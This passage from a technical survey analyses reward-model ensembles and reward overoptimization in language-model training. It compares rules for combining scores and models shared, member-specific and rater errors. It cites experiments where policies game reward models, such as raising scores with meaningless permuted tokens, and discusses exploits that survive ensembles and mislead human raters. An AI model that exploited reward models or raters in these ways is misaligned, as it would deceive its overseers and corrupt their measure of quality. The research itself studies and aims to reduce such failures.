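On the assistant task, the mean did best and the minimum did worst at every size. Taking the minimum of five models was barely better than using one. On summaries, the minimum slightly beat the mean when the members were small, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem in that setting. They describe the differences between rules as small overall, with the mean usually best or close to it.

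In reinforcement learning they compared the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, and again none was consistently better. A cautious rule should have helped most on the assistant task when the members were small and the KL penalty was weak, because overoptimization was severe there. Subtracting the standard deviation raised the final score from 0.041 to 0.240 when the members shared a pretrained model, but lowered it from 1.220 to 0.636 when they did not.

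Eisenstein and colleagues may have reached different results from Coste and colleagues partly because the two groups measured progress differently. Coste and colleagues recorded scores throughout a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained the policy roughly to convergence under each of several KL penalties. They argue that a policy from the middle of a run may not be the best one available at that distance from the starting model. They also observed exploits that every ensemble member rewarded, which left no disagreement to penalize.

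Both groups judged the final responses mainly with another reward model. Afrin and Shihab instead used school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. Five reward models scored 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 problems. The solution with the highest mean score was correct for 12 problems, and selecting by the minimum score or with the variance penalty gave 13 correct solutions each. The best single reward model, which the researchers chose on other data, picked correct solutions to nine. No rule differed from the mean by more than chance could explain.

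This audit was unlikely to detect a small advantage, because the language model that wrote the solutions was weak. Only about 3% of its solutions were correct, and only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct solution to choose. The audit did find a benefit from ensembling. Across all possible selections from the five reward models, using all five gave a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using one. The scores of the chosen solutions exceeded their quality by more under the cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, than under the mean.

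### Rare overestimates and ordinary noise

Much of this disagreement makes sense if the best rule depends on the kind of mistakes the members make. Suppose that each of five members predicts the raters' verdict exactly, except that it gives 10 undeserved points to its own random 1% of responses. Among 1,000 draws in best-of-n, about 49 responses will get undeserved points from at least one member, which makes their mean at least 2 points too high. Best-of-n on the mean will choose one of these 49 unless an accurately scored response is better than them by more than the error in their means.

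The minimum is too high only if all five members make the mistake on the same response, which happens once in ten billion responses. The median is too high if at least three do, which happens about once in 100,000. In this case the minimum is much safer than the mean, but the median would be nearly as good in practice.

Now suppose that each member's score is the raters' verdict plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Averaging five scores reduces the noise variance to 0.20. The minimum is about 1.16 points too low on average, which does no harm because it lowers every response's score equally. But the minimum's noise variance is 0.45, more than twice that of the mean, because it uses only the lowest score. The median's is about 0.29.

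If the verdicts also have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and verdict is 0.91 for the mean of five models, 0.83 for the minimum of five and 0.71 for a single model. The minimum is therefore better than a single model but worse than the mean, which is the order Eisenstein and colleagues found on the assistant task. The difference shrinks slowly as n grows, because the minimum is much too high only when all five scores are.

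Real reward models make both kinds of mistake, and which kind matters depends partly on the search method. Best-of-n with 32 or 64 draws mostly compares ordinary responses from an unchanged language model, so it will seldom find a rare overestimate, and averaging works well. PPO can move the policy towards unusual responses that one member greatly overrates. This would explain why Coste and colleagues found that caution helped more with PPO than with best-of-n. It does not explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning with the same KL penalty, caution helped one ensemble and hurt another.

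A developer who uses best-of-n with a few dozen draws has little reason to stop using the plain mean of the reward models' scores. Caution is better justified in long reinforcement-learning runs with small or noisy reward models, though the evidence comes mainly from one research group and from tests against a gold model.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation while the policy trains, so researchers have looked for versions that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share one network except for their final layers. With three such layers, PPO reached about the same gold score as with three separate models. Zhang and colleagues use a single reward model and estimate its uncertainty from how much its internal representation of a response differs from those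 of the training examples. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models from one pretrained model and average their parameters, which leaves a single model to run but no disagreement to penalize. In their summarization experiments, a policy trained on an average of six models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time, according to an AI judge. They compared parameter averaging with ordinary score averaging over only two members, so its advantage over a larger ensemble is uncertain. In their simplified theory, if each member learns a feature with probability p, averaging scores gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging parameters gives it p². A quirk that one member in ten learns would have a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, while a feature that every member learns would keep its full weight. As Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, if all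 the members reward length, the averaged model will probably do so too.

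## Whether the two procedures solve the same problem

An attacker with T substitutes and a developer with k reward models can write down nearly the same search. The attacker, who wants classifiers to report the wrong label y, looks for the

image x that maximizes: average over i of −L(f_i(x), y), with no pixel more than ε from its value in x₀

A developer who combines scores by taking the minimum looks for the

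policy π that maximizes: average over prompts and responses of min(r₁, …, r_k) − τ · KL(π ‖ starting policy)

The attacker and the developer both search for something that every available imitation of a judge scores highly, and both limit how far the search may move from its starting point. The developer requires stricter agreement, taking the minimum score where the attacker takes the average. Eisenstein and colleagues call training against a reward model a "semi-adversarial dynamic", and the differences between the two searches show how adversarial it is.

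### High scores that a response deserves

In a transfer attack, the correct label is fixed in advance. A photograph of a viaduct still shows a viaduct after the attacker alters its pixels, so a classifier that labels it a window screen is wrong. A policy optimized against reward models can raise its score by exploiting their mistakes, but also by writing better responses.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot separate these cases. If the true quality of some responses is higher or lower than we thought, and every member's error on each of them differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, all the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement between members. The whole ensemble can therefore give a high score to an excellent response or to a bad one that every member overrates.

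Experiments have found both. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a policy deliberately trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In only 7.6% of cases on new prompts, the reward model preferred the policy's response while the gold model preferred the alternative. The policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a worse outcome for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. Policies trained on them reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from style.

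A transfer rate for images therefore has no direct counterpart in policy training. It measures how often images that one model misclassifies are also misclassified by another. Many responses that score well under every reward model may contain no error, so the argument from transfer can apply only to bad responses that score well.

### Pixel limits and KL penalties

The pixel limit forbids large changes to any image, whereas the KL penalty allows large changes to the policy if the gain in reward offsets the penalty. With the penalty weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for making a response e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

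The two limits also serve different purposes. Attackers usually keep pixel changes small so that people will still recognize the original object, which steers the search towards images that fool classifiers but not people. Frequent transfer between classifiers is therefore weak evidence about transfer to humans. A policy, by contrast, may change the whole response, and a rater can read all of it.

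Small changes also work poorly on text. In the gold-model experiment from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, an attack that swapped words for synonyms never produced a response that the reward model scored above average and the gold model scored far below average. Most responses that exploit reward models seem to differ from good ones by more than small edits.

The KL penalty limits one kind of overfitting. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on transferability error that loosens as the mutual information between an adversarial image and the substitutes grows, meaning how much one could learn from the image about which substitutes the attacker used. For a policy, the mutual information between a response and the reward models cannot exceed the average KL divergence from the starting policy, provided the starting policy did not depend on the reward models. Best-of-64 has a KL of at most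 3.2 nats, so the chosen response can carry fewer than five bits of information about the ensemble. An attacker who may change each of 150,528 pixel values by up to 8/255 could encode hundreds of thousands of bits.

Best-of-n with a few dozen draws can therefore tailor its choice only loosely to the errors of particular ensemble members. Reinforcement learning can tailor its policy more closely, since some of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues went beyond a KL of 150. But exploiting an error that every possible ensemble shares requires no such tailoring. If all reward models overrate confident answers, one cannot tell from a confident answer which of them the developer used. The KL penalty restrains the policy's use of member-specific errors more than its use of shared ones. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers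 want the policy to move away from its starting point when this improves the responses.

### Gradients and samples

Attackers usually calculate which way to move every pixel, while a policy writes whole responses and receives one score for each. This makes the policy's search slower, but it can still succeed using only the scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) used a fixed random permutation to replace the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a policy wrote, so the reward model received meaningless text. At first the text scored −18.15 on average, and about 1% of responses beat reference answers by GPT-5. After reinforcement learning on the scores alone, the average was 43.78, compared with 17.48 for the reference answers, and the attack succeeded every time. The researchers attacked a single reward model, so they did not test whether a cautious ensemble would have stopped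 the policy.

An attacker can also look for a different flaw in each image, whereas a policy has to answer every prompt with the same parameters. Reinforcement learning should therefore favour behaviours that raise the reward across many prompts, such as writing longer summaries, which every member of one ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' work rewarded. A rater sees such a behaviour repeatedly and so has more chances to notice it.

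### Where the labels come from

In a strict transfer attack, the attacker never sees the target's answers, while reward models learn from the raters' choices, which should make it easier for errors to carry over. But some attackers also have the target's labels, as the researchers did with MetaMind. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest involving image classifiers, notes that such attackers can choose their probes to locate the target's decision boundary precisely.

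Raters usually label a fixed set of fairly ordinary responses before the search begins. All members of the ensemble can learn the raters' habits from these labels, including bad ones, but the labels make them similar to the raters mainly on the kind of responses that were labeled. When the policy later finds strange responses, the members have to extrapolate, and they may all do so in a way that no rater would.

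Developers can collect new labels during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says this helps, but warns that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. The new labels teach the reward models to mark down responses that raters recognize as bad, but also to score highly any bad responses that fool the raters. Several rounds of this should leave mainly exploits that raters miss, even if the developer uses only one reward model.

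### The argument in three premises

With these differences in view, the argument from transfer attacks to raters goes as follows:

1. Optimization against a cautious ensemble finds responses that all members overrate, where such responses are within reach.
2. What all members overrate, an unseen judge of the same kind tends to overrate.
3. Human raters are such a judge.

Therefore, surviving exploits tend to mislead raters.

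Premise 2 comes from image research. Liu and colleagues hypothesized almost the same thing before their experiment with five classifiers. Premise 3 extends the claim to people, and that experiment provides no evidence for or against the extension.

The conclusion needs a comparison, because some bad responses will mislead raters whatever the ensemble does. In its weak form, the claim is that

P(misleads a rater | all members overrate it) > P(misleads a rater | one given member overrates it)

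In its strong form, the claim is that the surviving exploits are exactly the ones most likely to mislead raters. This requires every bad response the ensemble accepts to be at least as likely to mislead a rater as any it rejects. Imagine an answer with a plausible but invented citation. Most raters will not look it up, but one reward model has learned enough about the subject to give the answer a low score. Because the ensemble uses the minimum score, it rejects an answer that would have misled most raters. Such cases are probably common wherever reward models can detect errors that raters don't have time to check for.

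Experiments on images also give little support to such an exact ranking. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares adversarial examples built on two substitutes that differed only in their random starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two substitutes agreed about transferability for only 14% of targeted examples and 27% of untargeted ones. The paper concludes that predicting whether a particular example will transfer is "practically impossible". An ensemble may predict better than a single substitute, but a high average transfer rate, which is all the weak claim needs, does not mean that anyone can rank individual exploits.

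### How many exploits survive, and how dangerous each one is

Adding a member to an ensemble can change both how many bad responses all the members overrate and how likely such a response is to mislead a rater. For a fixed set of bad responses, the likelihood can rise or fall, but the number can only fall or stay the same. This is because a response now counts only if the new member overrates it too.

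Suppose a policy could write 1,020 bad responses. Each reward model overrates 100 of the first 1,000, independently of the other models, and one in ten of these would mislead a rater. All the models overrate the remaining 20. The table compares two possible reasons for this shared error. In one case, the models have learned the raters' preference for a confident tone, and 16 of the 20 would mislead a rater. In the other, the models share a quirk from pretraining, such as overrating text without punctuation, and only one of the 20 would mislead a rater.

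| Members | Survivors | Would mislead a rater, if the models learned the raters' habit | Would mislead a rater, if the models share a quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 26 (22%) | 11 (9%) |
| 2 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 2 (7%) |
| 5 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 1 (5%) |

If the shared error comes from the raters, going from one member to five cuts the number of survivors to a sixth but makes each nearly four times as likely to be misleading. The developer is still better off, with 16 misleading responses instead of 26. If the shared error is a quirk of the models, there are fewer survivors and each is less likely to be misleading. A larger ensemble makes survivors more likely to be misleading only if its members share errors that raters also tend to make.

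The strong claim fails even in the case that favours it. Four of the 20 surviving responses would not mislead a rater, and the five-member ensemble rejects nearly all of the 100 misleading responses among the first 1,000.

The transfer rates that attack researchers report roughly measure how dangerous an exploit is once it has fooled every model in the ensemble. Developers mostly measure the average quality of a policy's responses, which also depends on how many such exploits there are and how often the policy uses them. Attack researchers can therefore be right that errors carry over, and developers can be right that ensembles help. The number of these exploits matters less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because a policy that finds one exploit for many prompts can use it in most of its responses.

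The number may also fall more slowly than a developer expects. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 language models all got the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) wrong. A calculation from the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.11%, although the paper notes that this simple calculation overstates the gap. These were question-answering models rather than reward models. Similarly, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) argues that an ensemble of image classifiers protects against adversarial examples only if they seldom transfer between its members, and that an attacker may defeat the whole ensemble by starting from the member whose adversarial examples transfer best.

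### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be doubtful if long optimization against a cautious ensemble produced no responses that all members overrate. The best-of-n runs by Coste and colleagues may not be such a case, even though the gold score never fell when they took the minimum of the members' scores. A steady gold score only shows that the gains at least made up for the losses, so some of the chosen responses may still have been overrated. A fair test also has to fix the amount of search in advance, because otherwise any failure to find an exploit could be explained by saying that none was "within reach".

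A test of premise 2 would hold out one reward model, as Liu and colleagues held out one classifier. The result would count against the premise if responses that fool all the other models fooled the held-out one no more often than responses that fool a single model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports only weak transfer of attacks on one leading reward model, and none between two others. But its search maximized the target's score minus 8 to 12 times the score of a second reward model. This favored responses on which the models disagreed, whereas premise 2 is about responses on which they agree.

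The held-out judge should not be trained on the same labels as the ensemble either, because shared labels alone would lead it to make some of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used two AI judges, one trained on the same preference data as their ensembles and one, PaLM 2, not trained on it. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the other judge.

Testing premise 3 requires human raters and responses whose quality can be verified without them, such as solutions with checkable answers. The raters would judge surviving exploits and exploits of single models without being told which were which. They should have as much time as the people who label training data, because hurried readers judge differently from slow, careful ones. If they detected the surviving exploits at least as often as the others, the premise would be false for those raters and that task.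 A small study that found no effect would provide little evidence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive.

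## Which errors remain after selection by an ensemble

Suppose a developer draws 64 responses to a prompt, scores each with five reward models and keeps the response with the highest mean score. That score partly reflects the quality of the response and partly reflects error. Some of the error comes from the raters, some from mistakes that all five models make, and some from mistakes that only one model makes. Given assumptions about how much quality and each kind of error vary from response to response, a short calculation shows how much each contributes to the highest score and how those contributions change as the developer adds models.

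### Four parts of a score

A single reward model's score differs from true quality by rater error plus model error. With several reward models, the model error splits into a part they share and a part they don't:

score from member j = true quality + rater error + shared model error + member-specific error of j

Three kinds of error can raise the score of a confident but false argument that 221 is prime. Rater error is the undeserved credit that raters give it when they are in a hurry. Shared model error is the extra credit, beyond what raters would give, that every reward model has learned to add for a list of checked divisors. Member-specific error is the further credit that one model adds because it happens to favour short answers.

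Only the last term differs between members, so the rule for combining scores can affect only that term. If all five members score a response one point higher, its mean, median and minimum all rise by one point. The two penalized means also rise by one point, because the spread of the scores stays the same. None of these rules removes rater error or shared model error.

### The best of 64 responses

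Assume that each part is normally distributed around zero and independent of the others, and that the developer averages J members. The variance of the ensemble's score is then

V = Var(quality) + Var(rater error) + Var(shared model error) + Var(member-specific error) / J

With normal distributions, each part makes up, on average, the same fraction of a high score as it does of the variance. The highest of n scores lies on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Multiplying the two gives

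average amount of a part in the chosen response = m · (variance of that part) / √V

This formula uses the variance already divided by J when the error is member-specific. Gao and colleagues used the same reasoning to split a score into gold reward and noise.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let the variances be 1 for true quality, 0.25 for rater error, 0.25 for shared model error and 1 for member-specific error. For 64 draws, m is about 2.34.

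| Members | True quality | Rater error | Shared model error | Member-specific error | Total error | Rater error as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 2.22 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.26 | 36% |
| 20 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 45% |
| no limit | 1.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 | 50% |

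Increasing the ensemble from one member to five raises true quality from 1.48 to 1.79 and cuts total error from 2.22 to 1.26. But rater error rises from 0.37 to 0.45, because with less noise in the score, selection depends more on everything else in it, including what raters wrongly like. Rater error therefore grows from 17% to 36% of the total.

The raters' score for the chosen response (true quality plus rater error) rises from 1.85 to 2.24, but rater error remains a fifth of it. The chosen responses are therefore better, and raters overrate them in the same proportion as before.

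The weak claim holds in this model. Responses that all members overrate are more likely to mislead raters than responses that one given member overrates. Here, a member overrates a response when the sum of the member's three errors is positive, and a response misleads raters when the rater error is positive. Half of all responses mislead raters, compared with 63% of those that one given member overrates and 85% of those that all five overrate. These percentages depend on the invented variances, but their order stays the same as long as rater error and member-specific error both vary.

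The strong claim, that the surviving exploits are exactly those most likely to mislead raters, would also require the ensemble to overrate responses in the same order as the raters do. Shared model error disturbs that order however many members there are, and it still makes up half of the error in the last row of the table. The claim therefore requires shared model error to be zero, and even then it holds exactly only in the limit of a very large ensemble. With five members and no shared model error, rater error would be 56% of the total.

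More draws do not change these shares. Increasing the number of draws from 64 to 1,000 raises m from 2.34 to 3.24, so every amount in the table grows by about 38%.

Normal distributions are a convenient assumption, but they have some empirical support. Aouad and colleagues found that a formula based on choosing among independent normal draws fitted their gold scores closely, explaining 97 to 99% of the variation. They also prove a ceiling on what any policy can gain:

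gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.17, so the first term in the braces allows a gain of up to 2.52σ, slightly more than the 2.34σ that 64 draws would yield if the score measured quality perfectly.

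The second term matters more for ensembles. It applies however a developer uses the M comparisons, so training fifty reward models on them instead of one does not raise it. But the theorem assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality, while real reward models start from pretrained language models that already contain a good deal of information about which answers are right.

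### When one part has heavy tails

In the normal model, more search always improves true quality, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong in the experiments where gold scores eventually fell.

Which errors remain after selection may depend partly on how heavy their tails are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true utility plus an independent error and keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average utility of the kept responses approaches the average of all responses as the threshold rises. This is because an extremely high score then most likely comes from an extremely large error, which is independent of the response's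 utility. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the kept responses grows without limit. Each theorem also requires some technical conditions.

Kwa and colleagues treat the error as one quantity, but what raters will think of a response depends on the error's source. In the five-member ensemble described earlier, one response in 1,000 might get 10 extra points from every member. (Because the extra is capped at 10, this is not strictly a heavy tail, but it has a similar effect over this range.) The extra points could be an error the reward models share, or the models could have learned them accurately from raters who overrate such responses by 10 points.

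| Draws | True quality | Raters' verdict, if the extra is shared model error | Raters' verdict, if the extra is rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 7.63 |

The scores are identical in the two cases, so the developer chooses the same responses and true quality falls by the same amount. If the extra points come from a heavy tail in rater error, the remaining exploits mislead raters almost by definition, and raters think the responses have improved enormously. If the points come from a heavy tail in shared model error, raters notice the decline and find the responses mediocre, which is the opposite of what the transfer argument predicts.

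A heavy tail in member-specific error is easier to deal with. Taking the minimum of the five members' scores removes nearly all of it, because the members will hardly ever all make a huge mistake about the same response.

A KL penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for large x. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises its average score by more than a point, at a KL of only about 0.013. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, raising the average by one point requires a KL of at least 0.5.

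*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits how much a policy can gain from extremely rare responses. Under any fixed divergence budget, the score then cannot grow without limit if the tails are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/x³.

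It is unclear how heavy the tails of real reward models' score distributions are. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 short responses written by a Llama model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the larger model's results were ambiguous and the smaller model's scores looked normal. The researchers also used gradients to search for strings the larger model would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

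These results suggest thin tails, but the researchers say they cannot rule out extreme scores elsewhere in the space of possible texts. The policy in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* found such scores on a different reward model. Both tests also measured whole scores from single models, so they don't show how thick the tail of an error shared by several models would be.

Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likelier reason that gold scores fell, because an error may be larger for some kinds of response than for others. In their example, quality is normal with variance 1, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, since only those have errors that can raise their scores. They state that the average quality of the top scorers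 tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because a response near the top of the middling range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a very high score. Either way, harder selection stops producing better responses, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy tail and the score is right on average.

Rater error could easily behave like this. An excellent proof and an obviously broken one may both be easy to judge, but a fluent proof with one wrong step is much easier to misjudge.

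### How many members an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab describe an ensemble by the correlation between its members' errors. If each member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members is ρ, then

variance of the mean error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The second formula gives the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. Survey statisticians have long used it for samples in which people from the same household or district give similar answers. Five members count as five if ρ is zero, but as only 1.67 if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of members counts as more than two, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as J grows. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four real reward models counted as about 1.5.

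The formula's result depends on the standard against which error is measured. In the normal illustration, each member's error relative to true quality has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is common to all members. So ρ is one third, and five members are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. An auditor who compares the scores with the raters' verdicts will not see the rater error. She will find a variance of 1.25, a correlation of 0.2 and an effective number of 2.8. When raters supply the standard, the members look more independent if a larger share of their common error comes from the raters.

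Correlated errors also limit the benefit of averaging outside machine learning. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the ensemble that combined COVID-19 forecasts for the US Centers for Disease Control reduced the forecasting error by 34% relative to a baseline, barely more than the best single model. If the members had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the reduction would have been 97%.

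### Why disagreement is a poor warning

Developers who penalize the variance of the members' scores hope that disagreement will reveal errors. For an error made up of a shared part and independent member-specific parts, Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the mean error = shared variance + (member-specific variance) / J

expected disagreement = (member-specific variance) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The second formula does not contain the shared variance. Disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging largely removes anyway, and it is blind to the part that remains.

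A developer who treats low disagreement as a sign of safety may therefore choose the less accurate of two ensembles. Suppose the errors of five reward models have a shared variance of 0.5 and a member-specific variance of 1. Their expected disagreement is 0.8, and their mean error has a variance of 0.7. Another five have a shared variance of 1.2 and a member-specific variance of 0.25. Their expected disagreement is only 0.2, but their mean error has a variance of 1.25.

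Disagreement is still useful for finding responses that one member greatly overrates, and with heavy-tailed member-specific errors such responses may be the main danger.

### How the damage grows with search

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far selection can go wrong. They assume that the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's. Let v be the variance of the normal distribution that limits the tails of the mean error. For the best of n candidates,

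expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log n)

expected loss of quality ≤ 2 · √(2v · log n)

The overstatement is how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality, ignoring any constant the ensemble adds to the scores of all responses to the prompt. The loss compares the winner with the best of the n candidates.

For the five-member ensemble in the normal illustration, v is 0.7. With 64 draws, the overstatement is 1.26, against a bound of 2.4, and the loss is 0.55, against a bound of 4.8. Both bounds hold but are loose, especially the bound on the loss. Afrin and Shihab found the same in simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, where the loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

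The formulas are more useful for showing what a developer can change. Changing the number of candidates has little effect, since squaring it from 64 to 4,096 raises both bounds by only 41%. Adding members helps until shared error dominates. In the illustration, even an unlimited ensemble would have a v of 0.5, which would lower the bound on overstatement only from 2.4 to 2.0.

The bounds also cover searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, provided that the errors still average zero and are no more widely spread given the search history so far. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition. If all members overrate long answers, the policy learns to write more of them, and the average error on its answers is no longer zero. Afrin and Shihab accordingly say that their result does not cover a policy and its evaluators changing together during training.

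### What the scores cannot reveal

The outcome of selection depends on the split between true quality, rater error and shared model error. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot estimate this split from the members' scores without further information or assumptions, because an equal and opposite change in every member's error can hide any change in true quality.

In the illustration, the three parts that all members share have variances that sum to 1.5. If all of that is true quality, best-of-64 with five members finds a response with a quality of 2.69. If it divides into 1, 0.25 and 0.25, as in the table, the figure is 1.79. If each part has a variance of 0.5, the figure is 0.90. The developer sees the same distribution of scores and the same disagreement in all three cases. Even with an unlimited number of members, the developer would know only the sum of the three parts for each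 response, not how it divides.

New labels from the same raters would reveal errors that the reward models share, because the ensemble's scores would differ from the raters' judgments. Detecting the raters' own errors requires a standard other than their judgment, such as an answer that can be checked.

### What an average of reward models converges to

A recent theorem appears more reassuring. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider the policy that best balances the mean of n reward models against a KL penalty. They prove that the gap between this policy's gold reward and what training directly on the gold reward would achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They present this as an explanation of why ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models.

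The proof has two steps. The gap in gold reward cannot exceed a constant times the typical distance between the averaged score and the gold reward. The squared distance is an average over all pairs of members:

(1/n²) · sum over i and j of the average product of error i and error j

Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution, such as separate training runs, whose mean equals the gold reward for every response. The products of two different members' errors then average zero. Only the n terms that pair a member with itself remain, so the squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

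If the members share an error, every product also contains the square of that error, and there are n² products:

squared distance = (average squared shared error) + (member-specific variance) / n

The first term does not shrink. The average still converges, but to the mean of the distribution the reward models are drawn from, and the policy approaches the one that training on that mean would produce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unbiased reward models, and they leave systematic bias to future work. Their experiments test other results in the paper, not this theorem.

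In the four-part model, best-of-64 selection with a perfect score would yield a response with a true quality of 2.34. If the raters could judge all 64 responses, they would choose one with a quality of 2.09. An unlimited ensemble with shared model error reaches 1.91, and an ensemble of five reaches 1.79. Most of the five-member ensemble's shortfall from the perfect score comes from errors that adding members cannot remove.

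The rate of convergence is also of little use for judging small ensembles. For bounded scores, the constant in the proof can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the proof gives an upper limit of about five billion for the constant. The actual constant may be smaller, but we can't tell from the theorem whether five reward models are enough.

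Monteiro Paes and colleagues define "gold reward" as a perfect measure of what users prefer. In the terms used here, that is the raters' verdict, which includes rater error. If the theorem's assumption holds, the ensemble has no shared model error, and its score converges to that verdict as the ensemble grows. In the limit, any bad response that the ensemble still rates highly is one that raters also rate highly. The strong claim is therefore true under the same condition that makes averaging provably work.

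Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe a training set that would leave this condition in doubt. Raters compare step-by-step answers only with other step-by-step answers, and short answers only with other short ones. A reward model can then add any constant to the scores of all step-by-step answers without changing its training loss, because the constant cancels in each comparison. The labels therefore don't determine the constant. If the random seed determines it, the members will disagree about it, and averaging will help. If the pretrained model from which all the members start determines it, they will favour the same style by about the same amount, and adding more members will not correct this.

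## How far reward models and AI judges make the same mistakes

Researchers cannot tell from the scores of an ensemble's members how much of their error is shared, so some have trained many reward models and checked how each rates responses that another chose. Others have given language models questions with known answers and counted how often the models got the same questions wrong.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

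Eisenstein and colleagues built their reward models in a way that let the team trace shared errors to a stage of training. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five runs used the same collection of web text but different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then finetuned each pretrained model five times per task, changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A pretrain ensemble consists of five models from different pretraining runs, and a finetune ensemble consists of five from the same run.

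Besides Reddit summaries and assistant replies, the researchers included a third task, summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The 25 models performed almost equally well on new examples like those in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter models picked the Reddit summary that raters preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more when each one chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the others scored its choices. The table gives average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models.

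| Scored by | Random summary | Chosen summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About 11% of the gain measured by the choosing model disappeared when a model with a different finetuning seed did the scoring, so that part came from quirks of one finetuning run. A further 13% disappeared when the scorer also came from a different pretraining run. A finetune ensemble can't average out this 13%, because all its members share it. The remaining 76% appeared in all the models' scores and includes true quality, rater error and any model error that a new pretraining run doesn't change. At the two smaller sizes, this remainder was 80% and 74%.

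This resembles testing a transfer attack on a held-out classifier, but 76% is not the rate at which errors transfer, because some of the agreed gain reflects real improvement.

The reward models often chose different summaries from the same 64 candidates. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run and the 1.6% that would be expected by chance.

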